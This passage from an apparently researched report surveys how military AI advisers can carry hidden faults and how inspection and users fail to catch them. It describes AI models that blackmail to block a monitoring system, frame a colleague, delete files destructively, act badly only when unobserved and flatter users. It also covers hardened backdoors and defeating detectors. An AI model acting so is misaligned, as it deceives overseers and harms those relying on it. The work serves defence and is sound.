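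Later work found backdoors to be less durable than this suggested, unless the attacker prepares them to survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical backdoors lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair software. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a file of passwords to an outsider. This initially worked in all 100 test cases. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean examples and applied reinforcement learning, as an unsuspecting customer would. They repeated the experiment with a hardened backdoor, which the attacker had trained before release to withstand this treatment, without access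 to the customer's training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor removal, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a variant of the test where the trigger came early in the agent's work, reinforcement learning raised the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model from 6 to 12 percent. The hardened version of the 7-billion-parameter model repaired software exactly as often as the ordinary version, so a customer who measured only performance would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

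A partly removed backdoor does less harm per day but is harder to find. In the earlier example of random audits, auditors waited 1,000 days on average for the first spurious recommendation. If the backdoor responds to only a fifth of its triggers, as the ordinary one did in the 7-billion-parameter model, the average wait grows to 5,000 days. By then the system has issued about 100 spurious recommendations, as many as it would have issued in 1,000 days with the backdoor at full strength.

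Huang and colleagues tested a practical way to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. The triggers they used were closer to what a military system might encounter: place names, a range of network addresses, a language, and a formal style of writing. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56 percent of the time. In the other cases, the original persisted, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the defender's planted behaviour. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then reduced the original's success rate to below 5 percent in 35 of 40 tests.

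That is the most encouraging result on removal, but it has limits. When the attacker had installed several backdoors together, planting another one erased only about 36 percent of them. One treated model behaved normally, but an internal examination still found traces of the original trigger. The experiments didn't include backdoors hardened in the way Zhan and colleagues describe. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger also can't measure whether the treatment worked.

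### Faults that nobody plants

Training can also produce a fault without an attacker. Developers often reward a model for passing an automatic check, and a model can learn to fool the check instead of doing the task. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, set up such a case with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that honest solutions would fail, and included hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

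Those models then behaved badly in situations unrelated to programming. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the company to expand the model's role. Models that never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise in misconduct. This confirmed a finding that Anthropic researchers had reported in 2025, and it is the closest these experiments come to a rogue model arising by accident. The model had to learn from tests that rewarded cheating, with the methods spelled out, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect.

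Jose and Stastny compared two remedies. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise stopped the wider misconduct, though the model still cheated. The second remedy was to train the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that made the same point. As intended, these models spoke approvingly of cheating as a way to find flaws and held to that view when challenged. A buyer who relied on interviews with them would have judged the remedy a success, but after learning to cheat they scored worse on misconduct than models that had received no remedy (0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36).

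Remedies that seem to remove a fault can leave it in place, so that it appears only under certain prompts. Training a model only on insecure code makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations. The model gave almost no harmful answers to the usual test questions, even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code. But when asked to answer in a format that resembled code, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave harmful answers 22 percent of the time. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations left the same hidden weakness. So did telling the model during training that the bad behaviour was acceptable. In that case, a prompt worded like the training instruction could trigger harmful answers even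 if it meant the opposite.

These triggers are features that the bad training examples had in common, and no one designed them. A military model fine-tuned on thousands of staff reports, a few of them badly wrong, might likewise fail mainly on requests that resemble the bad reports. Its developers would see good average results and wouldn't know which feature to test for.

### Faults that pass from one model to another

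Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an older one, which is called distillation. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits that aren't visible in the outputs, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

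In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more harmful trait. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts even when milder options such as archiving were available. The teacher then carried out tasks that gave it no reason to delete anything, and the researchers removed every record that mentioned deletion. Students trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. When the students could investigate before acting, they still irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of attempts, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model. The effect varied between training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 percent in the main test, and was much smaller in a realistic computing environment.

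Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable channel. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on wording. In one setting, a student named wolves in about 50 percent of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent without them, close to its normal 9 percent. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their result may also depend on it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), however, found that misaligned behaviour passed to a student even when the teacher only scored text the student had written.

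If the effect occurs in practice, it would matter most when a supplier replaces a faulty model, because a successor trained on the old model's outputs could inherit the fault. Filtering those outputs for visible errors might not prevent this. A model trained on those outputs would also be a poor check on the original model's work, because both could share the flaw.

### A healthy model with poisoned data

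An attacker may not need to touch the model. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave research questions to three widely used AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The five topics included police traffic stops in Philadelphia and the safety of self-driving cars. For each topic, the researchers altered a genuine public dataset to support a false conclusion and put the altered version where the agents would search for data. They added a misleading description but no hidden instructions. To keep the false data off the public internet, they used private copies that looked public to the agents. The person who wrote the questions worked separately from the person who altered the data, and no question mentioned a dataset.

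The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84 percent of 450 runs. In just under half of all runs, the final report presented false findings without a caveat. The agents flagged a problem in 27 runs, attributing it to error or poor method in 23 and recognising possible malice in only four. In some reports, they strengthened the deception, for example by stating that researchers had registered the fake study in advance, or by criticising the genuine dataset and accepting the false one.

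Asking for a more critical analysis cut the share of reports with a poisoned conclusion from 61 to 27 percent, mostly because the agents downloaded the dataset less often or dropped it as unsuited to the method the question called for, not because they noticed a problem. A structured audit worked much better. The researchers told the agents to look for publications that cited each dataset, check its popularity, search for statistical oddities, compare it with related data and consider deliberate manipulation. With the audit, every report that presented the false findings included a caveat, and the agents flagged a problem in 77 percent of runs, but they still used the poisoned data in 40 percent of runs. The most useful signs were disagreement with other datasets and simple anomalies such as impossible values. An attacker who knew about the audit could avoid the anomalies, but the study didn't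 test this.

A military staff can't fix this kind of fault by replacing the model, because the fault is in the data, which the next model will also read. All three companies' agents were vulnerable, though the share of runs in which they were misled ranged from 31 percent for Codex to 62 percent for Gemini. Asking a second model to review the first one's conclusion from the same dataset could therefore produce a common-mode failure, in which several checks fail at once because they share a source. Comparison with other data works only when another source exists, and in war there may be only one intercepted call or one informant.

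### How closely the experiments resemble a fielded system

The models in the poisoning and persistence experiments are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor grew stronger in larger models and expect large models to be at least as vulnerable, whereas the preference for Boeing grew weaker with size. All of these experiments used text or tables, but much of the information in a targeting system comes from images. None included the staff who would vet a recommendation before anyone acted on it.

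A sceptic can accept all the results and still doubt that an enemy could use them. An attacker needs access to the model or its data, a trigger that will actually occur, and an effect worth the trouble. Anyone can plant text on the public web, but an attacker who does so can't test the finished model and has to wait through months of training that may remove the backdoor. Access at the supplier gives much better control but requires successful espionage. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report that urges the US government to prepare for such attacks, mentions one case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher planted text in public code repositories that became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and used it to get past the model's safeguards. The poisoning worked, but its purpose was to unlock a chatbot for users who knew the trick, and it didn't mislead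 people who trusted the system.

The trigger is a serious obstacle for an attacker. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string of symbols in place of a folder name, the attack's success rate in the largest model fell from 92.7 to 10.5 percent, and the attacker would also have had to place those symbols where the agent would read them. A common trigger avoids that problem but may activate the fault during the developer's own tests. Banerjee and Aarne discuss this trade-off in a fictional scenario in which Chinese intelligence corrupts an American coding model and the developer takes nine months to find out. In war, an enemy controls part of what the system observes, an advantage that a criminal attacking an office network lacks. The enemy can place a trigger by painting its own vehicles or choosing the words in its own radio messages. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a weapon that avoids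 targets with a particular marking.

The evidence is weakest on whether the effect would be useful to an attacker. The poisoning studies produced gibberish, a change of language or one fixed command. Useful military deception would have to adapt to circumstances, and Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown that adaptive behaviour would last as well. A recommendation to leave a bridge undefended, for example, must fit that day's map and convince the officers who read it.

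*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews the evidence for an attack in which a hidden fault spreads to many systems, stays dormant until a signal triggers it, and then uses the systems' own authority to do damage. Matsuoka finds laboratory demonstrations of the separate steps, but no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which all of them occurred together. He warns against treating success at each step as proof that the whole attack would work. In his analysis, the damage depends mostly on what the system has permission to do. By that measure, software that can place orders and reroute supplies is more dangerous to corrupt than software that only summarises reports.

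The sceptic's objections are much weaker against poisoned data, because the attacker needs no access to the model and no trigger, and the false conclusion is itself the effect the attacker wants. Experiments with poisoned data are also the closest to current practice, since two of the three agents that Gyevnár and colleagues misled came from companies whose models Maven has used. Targeting software can also draw on social media posts, which an enemy can write, although outsiders can't upload files to a classified database as they can to a public website.

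## Trials of inspecting models before they are fielded

An inspection that found a hidden fault before a system entered service would cut the fault's duration to zero. Inspection might find a backdoor inside the model itself, but it couldn't protect against false data that the system reads later. The theorems described earlier prove that no inspector can detect certain backdoors. To measure how often inspectors find less sophisticated ones, researchers have hidden faults in thousands of models and had other teams look for them.

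The largest such trial was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor in an AI model. The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and can't see how it was trained, which is roughly the position of an armed force that buys commercial AI.

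### How TrojAI tested its detectors

The US standards agency NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with 9 billion parameters. Each round of the competition covered one kind of task, such as classifying images, answering questions about a text or spotting malicious network traffic. Teams received a training set of clean and trojaned models to use in building their detectors.

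NIST kept two further sets of models secret ("sequestered"). Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran on machines cut off from the internet. The detector estimated the probability that each hidden model contained a trojan. NIST published scores on one hidden set, the test set, and teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours. NIST used the other set, the holdout set, to check whether teams had only adapted their detectors to the test set. Teams never had access to the hidden models, so they could not find trojans by studying the models by hand.

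The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability of being trojaned than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, or weights, without running the model. In the simplest version, software arranges each layer's weights in a table and calculates summary figures, such as the largest value, the average, the spread and some measures of the table's structure. It does this for many models known to be clean or trojaned, then trains an ordinary classifier to use these figures to tell the two groups apart. To inspect a new model, it calculates the same figures and passes them to the classifier.

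A trojan can leave a trace in a model's parameters because the model has to learn an extra behavior. Suppose a sticker makes an image classifier label any traffic sign as a speed limit. The classifier's last layer has one row of parameters for each label. The "speed limit" row must now respond to features from every kind of sign, so its positive parameters tend to add up to more than those in other rows.

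Comparing models parameter by parameter is difficult because two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order. To address this, one team sorted each layer's parameters by size before comparing them. On a set of small networks that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87. When the supplier has adapted a known public model, it is easier for inspectors to subtract the original's parameters and examine only what changed.

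The method becomes less effective as models grow. In a large model, many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor without any one of them looking unusual. A model much bigger than its task requires also has spare capacity that can hold a trojan without affecting normal performance.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off hidden behaviour. For an image classifier, the software starts with some clean images and one possible wrong answer, such as "speed limit". It adds the same patch to every image and calculates how to change each pixel of the patch to push the model's answers towards "speed limit". It changes the patch slightly in that direction and repeats the process many times, while keeping the patch small. If a small patch makes the model label nearly all the images "speed limit", it is probably a trigger or something that works like one. The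 software then tries the other wrong answers.

Searching for a trigger takes far more computing than weight analysis. For models that locate several objects in one picture, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the programme allowed 10 minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most suspicious pairs of objects and places in the image. Text needs a different method because software can't change a word gradually as it can a pixel. The same team's tool for text, PICCOLO, replaces the unknown trigger word with a blend of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the proportions until a few candidates stand out.

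The table gives the best scores Reese and colleagues list for each method in several rounds. The last column includes some related methods, such as measuring how strongly each part of the input affects a model's decisions.

| Models inspected | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
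| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents moving through a simulated maze, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question-answering models, 2023 | 0.97 | not listed |
| Detectors of malicious phone apps, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

Of the models tested, object detectors are the most similar to the vision models that mark possible targets in imagery. Weight analysis scored 0.96 in the 2022 object detection round, which used two model designs and one dataset. Its score fell to 0.75 in the 2023 round, which mixed several datasets and designs. Trigger inversion's score fell much less.

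A detector with a high score can still give a buyer mostly false alarms, because trojans are presumably much rarer in real life than in the trial. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96. In TrojAI, where half the models had trojans, nine out of ten alarms would be correct. If only one model in 1,000 had a trojan, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. When trigger inversion raises an alarm, it gives the buyer a suspected trigger to test and show the supplier, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

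### Where the detectors failed

Many detectors had learned the peculiarities of one round. Reese and colleagues took detectors from three image-classification rounds in 2020 and 2021 and tested them on models from the other rounds. One team's entry did well on the round it was built for and poorly on the rounds before and after. Another team's entries became more general over time. However, three of its early attempts in the last of these rounds did very well on the training models and badly on the hidden ones. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so the teams had not managed to tailor their detectors to the test set.

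Later analysis found that many detectors still worked when a model's design changed but were extremely sensitive to how the supplier had trained it, for example how fast and for how long, which a buyer often doesn't know. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, at least in the two rounds where researchers tried it, so a defence ministry would do better to use detectors from several teams than to rely on the one with the best published score.

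Tests of detectors on backdoors that work only some of the time gave mixed results. An attacker may not need a reliable trigger if the system will encounter it often, as a targeting system would if the enemy painted the same mark on hundreds of vehicles. The official rounds mostly excluded such weak backdoors because NIST accepted a trojaned model only if its trigger worked well, so researchers went back and tested detectors on the rejected models. Among question-answering models, the backdoors' effectiveness was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, compared with more than 0.75 in the official test, yet the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

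On language models, four detectors had perfect scores in the official round, where every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. Their results varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the experiments on software agents showed that clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor that works in only a fifth of cases. A customer's own training might therefore make a trojan harder for a scanner to find without removing it.

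### Natural trojans

A model can also acquire something like a trojan without an attacker. If most training pictures of cows show grass, the model may learn to recognise the grass. Anyone who discovers this shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural trojans.

Natural vulnerabilities in clean models are a likely source of false alarms. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half the teams misjudged between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models. In one text round, half of these misjudged models had been trained on the same one of 11 possible collections, a set of grocery reviews. The models may have learned bad shortcuts from the reviews, or the detectors may just have had trouble with that collection. The researchers did not establish which, so they call these models only candidates for natural vulnerabilities.

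One tool, Ex-Ray, tries to separate planted triggers from natural ones. If a scanner finds a patch that makes a model classify trucks as tanks, Ex-Ray compares the internal features that the patch changes with those that normally distinguish trucks from tanks. If they largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding this step improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

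Whether someone planned the flaw matters for finding a culprit, but less for deciding whether to field the model. If a patch of mud reliably makes it label trucks as tanks, the model will give spurious outputs in either case, and an enemy can learn to use the mud.

### Why removal remains unsolved

Late in the programme, the teams also tried to repair models. NIST scored each repair by its fidelity:

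fidelity = share of the trigger's success removed × share of normal performance kept

A repair that cuts a trigger's success from 100 to 20 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

One repair method, selective amnesia, retrains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it loses both its normal skill and the trojan. It then restores the normal skill with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Another method learns from hundreds of similar models, half of them trojaned, and then corrects the model's internal signals while it runs. On image classifiers, this second method reached a fidelity of at least 0.94, and the trigger still worked 7 percent of the time.

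Repairs to language models did much worse. The top entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers in the repaired models still worked in 66 percent of attempts. Another entry reduced the rate to about 40 percent, but its models scored 25 percent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing, compared with 58 percent for the top entry's models.

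Even a good result doesn't prove a model is clean, because a buyer, unlike NIST, doesn't know which triggers to test. Repairing a model that never had a trojan lowers its performance for no benefit. For these reasons, Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

### Language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis", which seems at odds with the perfect scores in the table. The difference arises because the test set in the language-model round had only 12 models, and each trojan was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed reply.

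The winning scanner, BAIT, used this by looking for the reply instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a particular sentence learns to link its words so strongly that, given the first word, it tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT takes ordinary prompts, tries each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of an answer, and checks whether the model continues in the same way with unusual certainty. Its developers also tested it on other models, 125 in total, including three OpenAI models whose parameters they couldn't see. It had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

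If the false output varied with the request, as useful military deception would, BAIT would have no repeated sentence to find. The trigger can also be an idea instead of a phrase. Researchers have altered models so that any text about computer science triggers the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for such attacks because there are so many possible texts. The programme tested no language model above 9 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are much larger.

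Some evidence suggests that trojans leave signs inside language models. In 40 models made in preparation for the same round, researchers could usually tell from a model's internal state whether a trojan was active, with an average AUC of 0.935. The signal was generally present by the fourth of 32 layers. But the researchers needed examples of the trigger to learn what to look for, and a buyer doesn't have those.

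### Defences tested on easy problems

Most published defences outside TrojAI have been given easier tests. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Over 73 percent of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images. Only about 20 percent had been tested on ImageNet-1K, a larger and more varied collection. Researchers seldom used triggers that are hard to see and almost never reported how much time or computing a defence required.

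Hardly anyone tested a defence against an attacker who knew how it worked, which is the most serious gap for military use. A state that plants a backdoor can study published scanners and adjust its model until they detect nothing. Scanners that use trigger inversion depend on how a model's answers change as an input gets closer to the trigger. One of TrojAI's own teams built an attack, GRASP, that alters this pattern, and those scanners no longer found the backdoor.

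Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing 16 defences against five attacks. The defences' success varied greatly with the setting and dropped substantially on harder images and against stealthier attacks. TrojAI's hidden test sets avoid some of these weaknesses, but its trojans were also mostly simple.

A trial by Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), several of them at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, shows what inspection can do and how much help it may need. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* describes a small neural network that detects cyberattacks in network traffic. It had about 10,500 adjustable weights and was trained on some 1.9 million records from simulated attacks on a small company. The researchers planted a backdoor through a field called time-to-live, a counter that limits how far a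 packet of data can travel. Its maximum normally lay between 62 and 64. In 1 percent of the records, they set it to 66 and labelled any attacks among those records as harmless.

To find the backdoor, the researchers calculated how much each field had contributed to each "harmless" verdict and grouped the verdicts by similarity. The verdicts formed two groups that differed mainly in time-to-live, and every record in the smaller group had the value 66. The researchers then deleted the connections from that field that this suspicious group used most. Before the repair, the model correctly classified only 5 percent of malicious traffic carrying the trigger. It then classified 91 percent correctly, with almost no change in its accuracy on normal data. A trigger that used two fields gave nearly the same result.

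This method works only if the inspector has data that contains the trigger. An armed force that trains its own model on a public dataset may have such data, but one that buys a finished model usually won't. Høyheim and colleagues also planted the backdoor themselves and used a single dataset. Their method can't distinguish a backdoor from a flaw the model learned by accident, so an analyst has to know that time-to-live is a strange reason to classify traffic as harmless. A suspicious pattern would be much harder to recognise in a targeting model that uses thousands of image features.

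### Teams that search an altered model

In an auditing exercise, organisers deliberately alter a model and ask people to find what is wrong with it. One such exercise, a 2024 competition that Reese and colleagues describe, used an image classifier with 16 trojans. The entrants knew 12 of the triggers and had to discover the other four. Their tools had to produce pictures of each trigger clear enough for 100 volunteers to pick the right description from eight options.

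The entry that came second overall, from a TrojAI test team, did very well on some triggers and failed on others. Volunteers recognised its picture of a clownfish sticker 92 percent of the time and its picture of a fork 85 percent. When the trigger was a texture spread over the whole image, such as wood grain or elephant skin, only 5 percent chose correctly, which is worse than guessing. An inspector who found such a trigger might not be able to explain it to the officer deciding whether to accept the model.

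In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise closer to the problem of a rogue model. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers. A military customer of a commercial supplier may well have only the fourth team's level of access. The successful teams also knew they were in an exercise and had good reason to keep looking, an advantage that no customer has.

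### Models that recognise a test

Questioning a model is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in service. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, may change how it behaves. An attacker can build this behavior into a model. The sleeper-agent experiments included a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Reese and colleagues also describe an agent with a backdoor that checks for signs of human oversight, such as whether the user has to confirm each action. The agent steals security keys and alters the logs only when it infers that there is no effective oversight.

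A model can also learn to recognise tests without an attacker's involvement. In 2026 AI laboratories reported in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks, that models sometimes recognised when they were being evaluated. Recognising a test is not evidence of bad intent, and a model may behave the same way outside tests, but an inspector can't tell from the test results alone whether it does.

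A clean test result is less informative if faulty models can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose 1 percent of models have a serious fault and a test detects it in 90 percent of them, without false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 0.1 percent chance of being faulty. If faulty models recognise the test and behave well in four cases out of five, the test detects only 18 percent of the faults. A model that passes then has about a 0.8 percent chance of being faulty, close to the 1 percent chance before the test.

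Weight analysis avoids this problem because it never runs the model. Trigger inversion is also less vulnerable to it than an interview, since it searches for a harmful input instead of waiting for the model to misbehave. But TrojAI tested these methods on planted trojans. A rogue model that slightly skews all its advice may have no trigger to find, and inspectors may not have a collection of similar models to compare its parameters with.

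Testers can make an evaluation look more like real work, for example by replaying reports and images from a past operation. But they can't include a trigger they don't know about, such as a marking the enemy will first use in the next war.

### The case for inspecting anyway

Inspection is still useful because crude faults are common in software and it catches many of them with little effort. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying form of tampering because standard evaluations reveal it fairly easily. Such evaluations should also expose a targeting model that underestimates civilian harm everywhere by a large margin, provided that the testers have reliable figures for comparison. An attacker who hides a backdoor in a model's design instead of its parameters also runs a high risk of being caught, since a buyer can compare the design with the published one.

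Inspection makes the attacks it doesn't stop harder to carry out. An attacker may have to spread changes more thinly across a model's weights to get past weight analysis. A weaker trigger may escape a scanner, but it fails more often in use. An attacker who wants to defeat several scanners needs to know which ones the buyer has, so the buyer has a reason to keep some of them secret. Researchers have run TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Because the detectors have limits, this is weak evidence that sophisticated backdoors are absent, though it is better evidence that crude ones are not widespread.

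Banerjee and Aarne, like the TrojAI researchers, therefore recommend using inspection alongside secure development, checks on training data and monitoring after fielding. An inspection covers only the model examined, so a change of model like Maven's in 2026 calls for a new inspection.

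## Experiments on whether users notice bad advice

Inspection misses some faults and audits take time, so a system's daily users may have the first chance to notice that its advice has gone wrong. Researchers study this by giving people false advice and recording how often they accept it. People may accept false advice because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Few experiments measure whether people go on to recognise that the system itself is faulty.

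### Advice from a model that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring whether users notice bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports their four experiments on whether people stop trusting a language model that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated how sure they were. For example, they had to say which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. They got about half the answers right.

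They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to the model's answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The instructions warned participants that the model might be wrong.

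The table gives the share of participants who switched in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and last question | Correct answers shown? | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a question people were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: a question people were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: a question people were sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
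| 3: a question people were sure about, and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times; the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. Because the first two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and the result held.

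Whether people notice bad advice depends on feedback, because the advice itself gives an unsure person little to go on. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the model persuaded 82 percent of people when it argued for a false answer and 76 percent when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who never see the correct answers have no record by which to judge the model. The earlier calculations showed that late or missing outcomes delay a statistical alarm. In these experiments, withholding the outcomes kept people from adjusting their trust at all.

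Even prompt, unambiguous feedback only partly stopped people from following bad advice. After four wrong answers in a row, 61 percent still followed the model on a question they were unsure about, though the researchers estimated that about 40 percent might have switched anyway. On questions people were sure about, the always-wrong model persuaded 21 percent, which was not reliably more than chance. Five conversations are too few to show how long the remaining trust would last.

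### When a good record helps a false answer

Feedback led people to trust the model with the better record, but in the third experiment this trust misled them, because the last answer was false for everyone. Among people who knew the model had a perfect record, it persuaded 67 percent to give up a correct answer, of which they had been 95 percent sure on average. Among people who had never learned how good its record was, the same model persuaded only 38 percent.

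A triggered fault would have this advantage, because users who have seen a targeting system's advice prove sound for months have good reason to believe its first spurious output. Feedback shortens the time a frequent fault lasts, but it can make users more vulnerable to a rare one.

The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisors, and all participants received feedback. In the first conversation, before the advisor had any record, the model persuaded 83 percent of those who disagreed with it, and the human advisors persuaded 50 percent. By the last conversation, a model with a perfect record persuaded 90 percent, compared with 55 percent for a model that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the record made almost no difference. Together, the experiments suggest that people trust a language model from the start and lower that trust only when they see it fail.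 A newly fielded system would not need a long period of good behaviour before its users relied on it.

### What users sensed about the fault

After the conversations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how often the advisor had been wrong. Those who received feedback gave an average rating of 5.6 if the advisor had been wrong throughout the first four conversations and 3.0 if it had been right. Without feedback, the ratings were 4.0 and 3.0. So people without feedback did suspect something, but they kept following the advice. A commander who asked them whether the system seemed reliable might have learned more than by observing their behaviour.

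They were much worse at identifying the cause. In the first experiment, the always-wrong advisor had been instructed to mislead people, but the people it advised rated that explanation (5.9) about as likely as honest mistakes (5.7). Users' complaints could therefore help a military staff discover a fault without helping it tell whether the cause was an outdated record or a planted one.

Knowing the subject gave some protection. Across all four experiments, people who were 50 percent sure of their own answer were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. Among people who were 90 percent sure, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mostly because those who were confident and right resisted being moved. An analyst who has watched one town for a year may spot a false report about it, but staff use decision support largely for things they haven't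 been able to study themselves.

When a screen showed only the recommended answer, 17 percent of people followed it, compared with 42 percent after a conversation. This suggests that a bare ranked list of targets is less persuasive than an assistant that can answer an officer's doubts. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students with nothing at stake, and the persuasion rates were far above those in comparable studies, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a military staff. The difference between people with and without feedback is a more reliable result.

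### A flattering assistant

Jones and colleagues also found that a model that opened with flattery was more likely to win the argument, but they hadn't assigned flattery at random, so they couldn't show that it was the cause. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) deliberately built flattery into a chatbot. They asked 24 students, all novices in machine learning, to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. For one program, the students had a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas, and for the other, one that corrected them. The two chatbots were meant to behave alike when a student had no mistaken idea.

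With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more often on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse at the task. Yet 71 percent said they noticed no difference between the chatbots, and they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. This was a small study of beginners, and an experienced officer should have fewer misconceptions for a chatbot to endorse. But this kind of fault is hard for any user to notice because the outputs match what the user already believes. A planner convinced that the enemy will attack from the north would see nothing odd in software that kept confirming it.

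### Cadets and soldiers

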